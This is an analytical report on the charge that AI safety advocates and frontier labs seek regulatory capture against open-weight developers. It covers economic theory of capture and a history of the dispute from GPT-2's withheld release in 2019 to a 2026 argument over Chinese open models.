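# The charge that AI safety advocates seek regulatory advantage, and the debate over open-source AI

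## The accusation and the terms it uses

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems have warned that the technology could do catastrophic harm and have asked governments to regulate it. Critics see this as a business strategy in which the warnings help the companies get rules that keep rivals out. They argue that a rich developer can pay for licences, audits and safety tests that a small competitor cannot afford, and that developers who give their models away for anyone to download would suffer most. The dispute goes back to 2019, and in 2026 it is largely about what governments should do about freely downloadable models.

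In this report, a frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A safety advocate is anyone who argues for measures against severe harm from AI, whether or not a lab employs them.

### Three claims in one sentence

The accusation, in its simplest form, is that a lab wants a rule because the rule would make it money, and that the rule is therefore bad. This combines three claims: the lab would profit from the rule (benefit), the lab supports the rule because of that profit (motive), and the public would be better off without the rule (merit). People on both sides tend to argue as if proving one claim proved the others.

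A law can benefit a lab without that being the lab's reason for supporting it. Suppose a lab already tests whether its models would help someone build a biological weapon, and backs a law requiring every developer to run the same tests. The law adds no costs for this lab and some for its competitors, so the claim that the lab benefits is true. Its managers may still back the law because the weapons frighten them, which would also explain why they ran the tests before any law required them. If they care only about the money, the claim about their motive is true as well, but that doesn't show whether the tests prevent any harm.

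A rule can also be bad even if nobody profits from it, and a greedy lab can misjudge its interests and lobby for a rule that ends up hurting it.

### How a firm can profit from a rule that binds it

Economists have argued for half a century that regulation can benefit an industry even though its companies must pay to comply. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and price-fixing. Cash is the most obvious but often the least attractive, because every newcomer to the industry would claim a share of it. Control over entry avoids this problem. Stigler cited the Civil Aeronautics Board,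 the American airline regulator, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's best example is trucking. In the early 1930s, American railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks, and every state regulated truck size and weight. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. It is hard to think of a road-safety reason for the difference. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where rail hauls were long, which is where trucks threatened railroads least. He also found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where roads were better. He took the road variable to represent public concern about highway damage. So even in his best example, the railroads' interest was one of several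 influences.

Critics of AI regulation draw on this tradition. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Stigler to argue that new technology laws concentrate benefits on a few organised firms and spread the costs thinly over everyone else, so companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Stigler also thought, in a part of his article that gets less attention, that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. His theory therefore predicts favours for small firms already in an industry as well as barriers to new ones. For example, when the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got a quota of 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest got 3.8 percent.

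Stigler wrote about whole industries, but the accusation against the labs is about one firm, or a few, gaining at the expense of others in the same business. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) offers a closer model. It compares two ways to hurt a competitor. A firm that sells below cost loses money at once and can only hope to recover it later, whereas a firm that raises its competitors' production costs can gain immediately, even if they stay in business, because they cut back and the price rises. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

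The model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. Say a rule raises the dominant firm's average cost by ΔAC and the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) by ΔMC. The fringe now supplies less at any given price, which leaves more customers for the dominant firm. If that firm keeps its own output unchanged, the price rises by approximately

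Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d)

where s is the number of extra units the fringe would supply if the price went up by a dollar, and d is the number of units by which customers would cut their purchases. (Salop and Scheffman put this in elasticities; the content is the same.) The dominant firm gains if Δp is larger than ΔAC.

For example, if a rule adds $1 per unit to the large firm's costs and $5 to the small firms' costs, and s and d are equal, the price rises by $2.50 and the large firm earns $1.50 more per unit than before. If customers are quicker to stop buying, so that d is nine times as large as s, the price rises by only 50 cents and the large firm earns 50 cents less per unit than before, even though the rule still adds five times as much to its rivals' costs as to its own.

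A firm can gain more from a rule than it pays to comply, so a lab's common reply that "this rule would cost us money too" does not refute the claim that it would benefit. Critics often point out that compliance burdens small developers more, but this does not establish the claim either, because whether the lab benefits also depends on what customers do when the price rises.

### From benefit to motive

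In a later note, Stigler wrote that a policy's truly intended effects "should be deduced from the actual effects", which means inferring motive from who benefits. Most casual versions of the accusation rely on this inference, but it is weak. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so a search for winners, and for organisations that represent them, is virtually certain to succeed.

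Their own definition asks for more. Regulatory capture, for Carpenter and Moss, means that the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Someone who alleges it should

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
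- show that the industry meant to bring the shift about, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Showing that an industry gained from a rule doesn't meet this test, since luck, error or a rule that serves the public could explain the gain. American factories had to meet a federal standard for cotton dust, and once the large firms had complied, they stopped asking for changes to it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi presumed that they now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law or broad public support could also explain why the firms stopped. A lab that backs a mandate for tests it already runs is in the same position as those firms, and that fact alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

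Carpenter and Moss set a high standard of proof, perhaps too high. They admit that insisting on intent may lead them to miss real cases, and they have doubts about the proof even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the nearest thing to a full demonstration. Executives seldom write down that they want a safety law in order to ruin a competitor. A critic can fairly say that a standard almost nobody could meet lets the guilty escape the charge.

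The standard image of mixed motives in this debate comes from Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had noticed that companies did not always oppose costly regulations and sometimes feared losing them. His example was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they get the trade while the legal sellers are closed. Regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer.

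The Baptists in this story are sincere, so calling safety advocates "Baptists" grants that they believe what they say. That is a different complaint from saying that they seek an advantage. The charge against a lab is that one organisation plays both parts, a possibility Yandle came to later. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) describes companies in the climate debate as bootleggers in Baptist costume. It also suggests telling the two apart by the details of the rule they want. A Baptist might want to ban drinking on Sundays, while a bootlegger wants to ban only the selling, because he wants less competition but not less drinking. Yandle's main example was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal and most environmental groups celebrated the law.

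### From motive to merit

A rule still has to be judged on its merits, even if its advocates are proven to have had a bad motive. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where special interests have made a rule worse than it could be but still better than no rule. Even a rule written wholly to serve an industry can count as weakly captured if the public still gains from it. In the conclusion to the same book, they suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak capture. They base this on mostly American agencies with long histories, which no AI regulator has yet.

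Drug approval rules can benefit both large firms and the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that big companies can afford the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, but that the requirement may still protect health on balance.

The theory of raising rivals' costs also doesn't settle whether a safety rule that burdens competitors is harmful overall. Salop and Scheffman (1986) showed in *Cost-Raising Strategies* that raising rivals' costs can increase or reduce total welfare, because buyers may pay more but production may also move from a high-cost firm to a lower-cost one. Their main calculation counts only the gains and losses of buyers and sellers in that market. The most important consideration for a safety rule is the harm it prevents to everyone else, which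 has to be estimated separately.

Careful writers on AI keep these claims separate. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expect the market for the best models to tend toward natural monopoly, because training costs a great deal and serving one more user costs little. They warn of strategic lobbying and growing regulatory capture, and they also ask regulators to set safety standards for those models. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out how regulators might approve frontier AI systems, lists successful lobbying by large firms against smaller competitors among the possible drawbacks.

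### Two opposite things called capture

So far "capture" has meant rules that an incumbent wants because they burden someone else. Many people who study AI policy use the word for the reverse. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports that its expert interviewees mainly feared absent, weak or lopsided regulation. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* uses "corporate capture" for public bodies that come to serve corporations rather than people.

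This second sense is at least as old as the first. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss, who reprint the letter, point out that it records the forecast of one man with a stake in the matter and is not evidence of what the commission later did.

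The definition of regulatory capture covers both adding and weakening rules, since a firm can turn policy away from the public interest either way. But if a lab that supports a bill and a lab that opposes it are both said to be seeking capture, the term doesn't distinguish between them. To make that distinction, a critic first has to say which rule the public needs.

### Open, open-weight and closed models

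The rivals referred to in the accusation are mostly developers of open models. Training a model adjusts its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights on its own servers and sells access. It can log what customers ask, block some of them, add filters, and change or withdraw the model at short notice. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model in July 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, free for research and commercial use. In the strict sense, "open-source" also requires releasing the code and enough information about the training data for others to study the model and rebuild it. People commonly use the term for any open-weight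 model, and Vipra and Korinek also use it loosely when they discuss Meta's releases.

After an open release, the developer can publish an improved version, withhold the next model, or sue someone who breaks the licence. But it cannot recall the copies, see how people use them, or make anyone install a correction. Users can also train the model further, and a modest amount of training can stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The wording of a rule therefore matters a great deal. A duty to test a model before release applies to both open and closed developers, but a duty to be able to shut down every copy is easy for a closed lab to meet and impossible for an open-weight developer.

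Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, makes the camps harder to separate. A developer sends a stronger model many prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This requires access to the stronger model's replies but not its weights. Vipra and Korinek mention Alpaca, an early open model trained on the outputs of closed ones. A closed lab can forbid distillation in its terms of service and watch for suspicious accounts. When it complains about the practice, it is defending its investment, though it may have other motives too.

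### Who the safety advocates are

Critics usually accuse "the AI safety people" or "the doomers" as if they were one party. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes a diverse ecosystem of AI safety advocates but casts all of them as the Baptists in Yandle's story. These advocates stand to gain very different things.

All three claims apply directly to lab executives, who speak for a company with products to sell and usually own part of it. Lab employees often hold shares too, but they don't set the company's lobbying position, and some publicly disagree with it or resign. Independent nonprofits don't sell models, so a rule that hurts a lab's competitors brings their staff no revenue. A critic extending the claim about motive to them has to trace it through their donors. Some of those donors have also invested in labs, so it is fair to ask whether that motive lies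 behind a particular grant, but the donor's investment alone doesn't prove that it does.

Academics' salaries don't depend on any of this, but their research budgets sometimes do. The Brookings Institution, which discloses support from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, published Vipra and Korinek's paper, which warns about market power and capture. Vipra also had a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. A reader could cite this funding to call the paper a product of either Big Tech or the safety movement, but neither label would help them judge whether the market tends toward monopoly.

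Another version of the charge fits the nonprofits better. Carpenter and Moss allow that groups other than industry can capture a regulation, and give the example of activists who value safety more than the public does. An advocate with no money at stake could push a government into rules stricter than most citizens would choose. To make that case, a critic would need evidence of how much risk the public will accept, and the advocates' finances would be irrelevant.

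## How the accusation arose, 2019 to 2025

### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

The accusation began before any lab had asked for a law. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, could often continue an opening line for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth of the size but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), seven employees explained that they feared people would use the full model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as fake news and spam. Three of the seven, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic.

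AI researchers normally shared their models. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research group was known to have kept AI work secret on safety grounds before. The OpenAI staff called the decision an experiment and admitted that others could reproduce the model. They wanted time for a discussion about what researchers should publish. They asked governments only for more monitoring of how AI spreads and affects society, so nobody could yet accuse them of wanting a rule that would hurt competitors.

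Critics accused OpenAI of wanting attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, had called the announcement a fear-mongering publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to "existential fear-mongering about vague threats".

A second complaint was that students and academics with few resources would suffer from losing access, while malicious groups would copy the model anyway. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, made this argument and wrote that OpenAI was using its influence to make research "more closed and inaccessible" (The Verge, reposted by The Lowdown Blog, 2019).

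In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, guessed that training the full GPT-2 model, which OpenAI had withheld, would take ten rented servers for a month. At $7.34 an hour each, that came to roughly $50,000, which he doubled to allow for trial and error. He argued that a small organisation couldn't spend $100,000 on copying the model but a foreign government that wanted to swing an election could, so withholding it would hold back people who might build defences more than the likeliest attackers. Howard also thought a couple of months' warning was worth having, and he ended by saying that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model. His estimate is an early version of the argument about cost barriers, though the cost here came from a lab's secrecy rather than a law.

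Some critics debated the merits of withholding the full GPT-2 model rather than OpenAI's motives. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), the researcher Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that governments have to restrict destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once everybody knows about them, so OpenAI should publicise GPT-2's abilities as widely as possible. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, in the same magazine, defended OpenAI's decision, replying that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

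The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, in a post that Zeus News copied, thought that those who called OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 a stunt and those who disagreed might both be partly right. He found it plausible that the fake articles had alarmed OpenAI's staff, but he pointed to the lab's history of using its blog to win outsize press coverage for immature work. He also saw little reason to withhold GPT-2, because he considered it an ordinary advance that any of dozens of strong labs would soon have matched.

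Toby Shevlane interviewed a senior member of OpenAI for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. The interviewee recalled colleagues urging the lab not to release the model before the American midterm elections of 2018, and said that the decision was also symbolic. Staff wanted to start changing publication habits while the stakes were low, and to frame the discussion before Google made a similar announcement, which they expected soon. The interviewee had a reputation to protect, but the account includes a motive that the public announcement had played down, and that motive concerned influence over other researchers more than money.

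Shevlane also explains why researchers were so quick to suspect self-interest. Academics already resented the credit that company labs received for incremental work, and a lab that warns about a dangerous new ability can hardly avoid appearing to boast of inventing it. The same difficulty applies to every later warning from a lab about its own products.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months and published the full version in November 2019. In the meantime, researchers watched public forums for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that they found some talk of spam and phishing but no working code, and that the people talking showed little technical understanding. Students at Brown University had already published a similar model. Partners at Cornell University found that readers gave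 the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so holding back the last version gained little. These findings are weak evidence of a false alarm, because the researchers admitted that they couldn't observe governments or skilled criminals, and the delay may itself have helped. Still, critics remembered that OpenAI had predicted harm and that little visible harm had followed.

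At this point OpenAI had no regulation to benefit from, and it had eventually released GPT-2 for free. In 2020 it offered its next model, GPT-3, only as a paid service on its own servers, so keeping a model closed was now part of both its safety policy and its business model.

### A leaked memo and a request for licences

Two events twelve days apart in May 2023 gave critics a possible motive for the labs to seek regulation and a proposed rule that fit it. The first came on 4 May, when the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis published an internal Google document under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat is the investor Warren Buffett's term for whatever protects a company's profits from competitors. Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google. He claimed that Google was losing its lead to open-source developers, who were building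 on LLaMA, a Meta model that had leaked earlier that year. With $100 and a 13-billion-parameter model, he wrote, they were doing things that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters.

In *Leaked Google document*, the developer Willison (2023) called the memo the most interesting writing about language models he had seen in a while. Patel and Ahmad (2023), who published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, warned that it gave one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Sernau, who wrote it, worked for Google, not OpenAI. He advised learning from open-source developers and working with them, and didn't suggest asking the government to stop them. The memo is nonetheless often cited as if the industry had confessed to fearing open models.

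On 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems, as PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported. The agency could withdraw a licence from a company that broke safety standards, and outside auditors would check compliance. GeekWire (2023) noted that he wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies able to train such systems, including OpenAI. He also asked the senators not to hold back smaller companies and open-source developers whose models fell below the threshold for licensing.

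Of the rules in this history, a licence comes closest to the control over entry that Stigler described. The objection came up at the hearing itself. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent critic of the labs, among the other witnesses. Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI to a new agency. Marcus favoured an agency but was among those who warned about regulatory capture, in which the burdens keep out small companies while nothing else really changes.

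Altman's exemption for small developers partly rebuts the charge, because the licence would at first have applied mainly to OpenAI and a few companies of similar size. But training a model of any given ability gets cheaper over time, so a fixed threshold would eventually have covered developers who give their models away. A threshold that rose as the most advanced models improved would have avoided this, but Altman had given senators only an outline, without the details needed to determine who would benefit. Critics also doubted his sincerity when they learned that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act during the same period.

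### Andreessen borrows the bootleggers

Three weeks later, on 6 June 2023, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the accusation its best-known form in a 7,000-word essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He explained that a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

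Andreessen (2023) titled one section "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI", after Yandle's coalition. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI will cause disaster without new rules, while his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI suppliers protected from startups and open-source competitors. He also suggested that academics, activists and journalists paid to criticise AI are probably bootleggers too, even if they look like Baptists.

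This extension weakens the idea, because Yandle's bootlegger profits from the rule itself, while a professor who receives a grant to study AI risk profits from public worry and could lose the grant if a law removed the worry. The test also applies to both sides, since Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups and would benefit from looser rules. The label spread much further than Andreessen's concession that naming people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer. Most of the essay consists of his answers to those arguments.

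His colleague Martin Casado made the argument on its merits in a statement for Senator Chuck Schumer. Casado compared open-source software to peer review and claimed that scrutiny by many outside programmers makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary".

### Amodei on open-source models

Altman had asked senators to regulate open-source developers lightly. On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the same subcommittee that the larger open models worried him. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he described work with biosecurity experts on whether language models could help someone build a biological weapon. Models at the time could supply only some of the missing steps, but he saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of them within two or three years. He asked Congress for a testing and auditing regime for new, more powerful models.

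Senator Richard Blumenthal then raised open-source AI, speaking of both its advantages and its security risks, according to his office. Amodei considered small and medium-sized open models harmless and good for science. But he thought releasing ever larger ones led down a very dangerous path, because developers can't monitor or withdraw open models.

Critics still cite this exchange, and it fits their account because the head of a closed lab told legislators that his open competitors' approach was dangerous. But it proves less about his motive than they suppose. Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher in Montreal with no model to sell, sat beside him and also warned that open release of a dangerous system would hand it to bad actors. Amodei had signed the GPT-2 announcement four years earlier, when OpenAI had no product whose sales an open release could have hurt. He may have been wrong about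 the danger in 2023, but he didn't invent the worry to protect Anthropic's revenue.

### October 2023

Critics had mostly spoken of "CEOs" and "big companies" until 29 October 2023, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind by name. He wrote on X that they were engaged in massive corporate lobbying and attempting to capture the regulation of the AI industry. He told Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, that Tegmark and scientists like Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were giving arguments to people who wanted to ban open research. LeCun said that if those people succeeded, a few companies would control AI, which he considered the real catastrophe.

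The next day the *Australian Financial Review* published an interview with Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded Google's deep learning team. Ng claimed that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and so were spreading fear of human extinction, which lobbyists then used to argue for damaging laws. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that big technology companies created the fear of it. His example is a good answer to a claim about everyone who warns of extinction, but it doesn't clear any particular company.

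LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a stake. Because of its Llama models, a restriction on open weights would have hurt it more than any other large American company. But LeCun had defended open research for years, so his commercial interest, like Amodei's, matched a long-held belief.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on 31 October, the day before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international AI safety summit. LeCun and Ng were among the first signers. The signers acknowledged that people can abuse open models, but said the same of proprietary ones, and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They warned that governments which hurried into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. They accused nobody of bad faith, and they asked for investment in several approaches to openness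 while leaving room for rules. This made the statement easier to sign for people who wanted AI regulated but did not want a few companies to control it.

The same arguments returned in 2024 in the fight over California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. By then the accusation had become a routine part of the debate, which a model from China later disrupted.

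### DeepSeek and OpenAI's submission

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Its scores on mathematics and programming tests were close to those of o1, OpenAI's best publicly available model at the time, and DeepSeek let anyone download and modify the weights. On 27 January Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion.

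Each camp found support in R1. Supporters of open models could argue that American restrictions would now hold back American developers and leave the field to Chinese ones. The closed labs could describe an open model as a foreign threat and, if DeepSeek had distilled it from their own, as stolen. OpenAI said it had evidence of distillation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's new adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, repeated the claim on television, so the White House was then siding with a closed lab against an open competitor.

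On 13 March 2025, OpenAI's submission to the White House for a national AI plan described DeepSeek as subsidised and controlled by the Chinese state, and compared it to Huawei, the telecoms company that the United States had spent years shutting out of Western networks. It proposed that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese-made AI equipment, along with any Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. Critics said OpenAI was asking the government to remove a free competitor. They noted that a copy of DeepSeek's R1 model on a user's own computer sends no data to China, so the privacy argument applied to DeepSeek's app and not to its weights. An OpenAI spokesperson then told reporters that the company wasn't seeking to restrict people who use DeepSeek's models, and that its proposal was meant to set conditions on foreign countries' access to American chips.

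In the same document, OpenAI asked Washington to relieve AI companies of state laws. A critic could find both kinds of capture in it, a burden for a rival and relief for OpenAI. The safety argument had also shifted from what criminals or terrorists might do with any powerful model, which the labs had discussed in 2019 and 2023, to which country a model came from.

When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his 2023 appearance. He told the senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous, although he had asked for something very similar two years earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the accusation, because if OpenAI had wanted licences to keep out open competitors, it had far more reason to want them after R1. Altman may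 have judged that a Republican Washington would never grant them, or he may never have expected to get them. OpenAI no longer looked like a company pleading for regulation, and the accusation shifted to Anthropic.

### Sacks and Anthropic, October 2025

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, published an essay titled "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, and 404 Media quotes him describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. The essay was about attitudes, and it was unclear what law, if any, he wanted.

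Sacks answered the next day on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic had opposed a proposal in Congress to suspend state AI laws for ten years, and in September it had endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish their safety practices. The *Bloomberg* columnist Dave Lee wrote in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025) that the post intensified a frustration that had been building for months.

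Chollet and the EFF complained of fear-mongering in 2019, when Clark was defending the decision on GPT-2, and LeCun added an accusation of regulatory capture in 2023. Those critics could damage a lab's reputation. Sacks used both phrases as AI adviser to a president whose administration wanted to stop states from regulating AI. That administration could also reward or punish companies through contracts and export rules. Sacks was also a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists had done the most to popularise the charge.

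Sacks's complaint also differed from that of earlier critics, who had mainly feared that a licensing scheme could have kept open-source developers out of the market. He objected on behalf of startups to state laws that mostly required disclosure. Whether such laws hurt startups depends on their text. Sacks also claimed that one company was chiefly responsible for the laws. Supporting that claim would require evidence that legislators would otherwise have done little, which his post did not include.

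Clark told *Bloomberg* that the attack was "perplexing" and that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman publicly defended the company, and Amodei issued a rebuttal on 21 October. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, who had said that AI would probably both help and hurt people and that policy should maximise the good and minimise the bad.

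The text of SB 53 gave Amodei a stronger defense against the charge of regulatory capture than his agreement with the vice president, which has little bearing on it. The law places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei said that Anthropic had supported this exemption for smaller companies and proposed an early version of it, and that startups were among its most important customers. A company that wanted to use SB 53 to crush startups would be unlikely to ask the legislature to exempt them. The exemption does not help a very large company that releases open-weight models, though, and eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on such models.

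## The case that safety rules would protect closed labs

Amodei made that denial during a dispute over Chinese models, and the dispute gave critics of the closed labs their best example so far. They had long argued in general terms that regulation would shut out open developers. In July 2026 they could name the models American companies could lose access to, the two labs likely to get the business, and several measures officials had already considered.

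### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. In blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for general text, at roughly 40 percent lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But Moonshot acknowledged that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", according to Lawfare.

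By then Sacks had given up his title as the president's AI adviser, though he still had influence in the White House. On 17 July he wrote that K3's results were concerning and that America was "tying itself in knots", partly through a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. He told Axios that the danger was "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". Five weeks earlier Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

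This argument has a problem. If Chinese developers can ignore an American approval process, the process slows American labs and helps their Chinese competitors, so Anthropic would be lobbying against its own interest. A closed lab would profit only if the government also kept the Chinese models out, and Sacks soon accused the labs of wanting that too.

The immediate provocation was a thread on X by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then worked at a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, Ball praised K3 but called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". He thought that nobody could govern them and that they discouraged investment in computing. He predicted that the state would end up running AI, which he dreaded and called "full AI communism". He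 also guessed that the administration would find a ban unnecessary, because agencies could create enough doubt about the legal risk of Chinese models that regulated companies would drop them without being told to.

Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, which would benefit Ball's new employer, OpenAI. Ball replied that he hadn't meant to recommend "ill-justified soft-law discouragement" of Chinese models, as Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported. But he had called it the administration's "best strategy", so Sacks's reading had some basis. The thread is still weak evidence about OpenAI's lobbying, because it records one employee's forecast.

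Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) challenged Ball's economics. It argued that customers who leave the frontier labs have decided the best models aren't worth the extra money, which is ordinary competition. It also argued that Ball can't claim both that the most advanced models remain valuable and that open weights will destroy the investment needed to build them. But the two claims can be consistent, since companies would spend less on finding a valuable new drug if a rival could copy it within months.

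On 19 July Sacks made the charge directly. He wrote that the leading closed labs, "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. The next day Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that a ban was gaining support inside the administration. In 2025, according to its sources, officials had considered four measures:

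- adding Chinese labs to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence;
- a security advisory that would discourage companies from using Chinese models;
- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach;
- rules against Chinese open models under powers meant to protect supply chains.

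Officials who feared for innovation had stopped all four, but some of those officials had since left. One source close to the administration also told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. This is the most direct evidence of lobbying in the dispute, but it comes from one anonymous person who named neither the labs nor the allies. The evidence on the other side is Amodei's denial and a statement by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that he personally had not discussed banning Chinese open models with the administration.

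### The accusation of distillation

Officials then gave a reason for acting against Moonshot that had little to do with safety. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable model and trained K3 on Nvidia servers that American law barred it from having. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called such distillation theft and threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry also rejected the accusation and argued that developers in both countries commonly use distillation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

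In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios praised "legitimate AI distillation" for producing smaller and more efficient models, but called large-scale, covert distillation of American technology unacceptable. That distinction would let the government punish Chinese companies and still claim to support open models. The same article reported that British and American government testers had found K3's cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models, which made an emergency ban on safety grounds harder to justify.

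### Two letters

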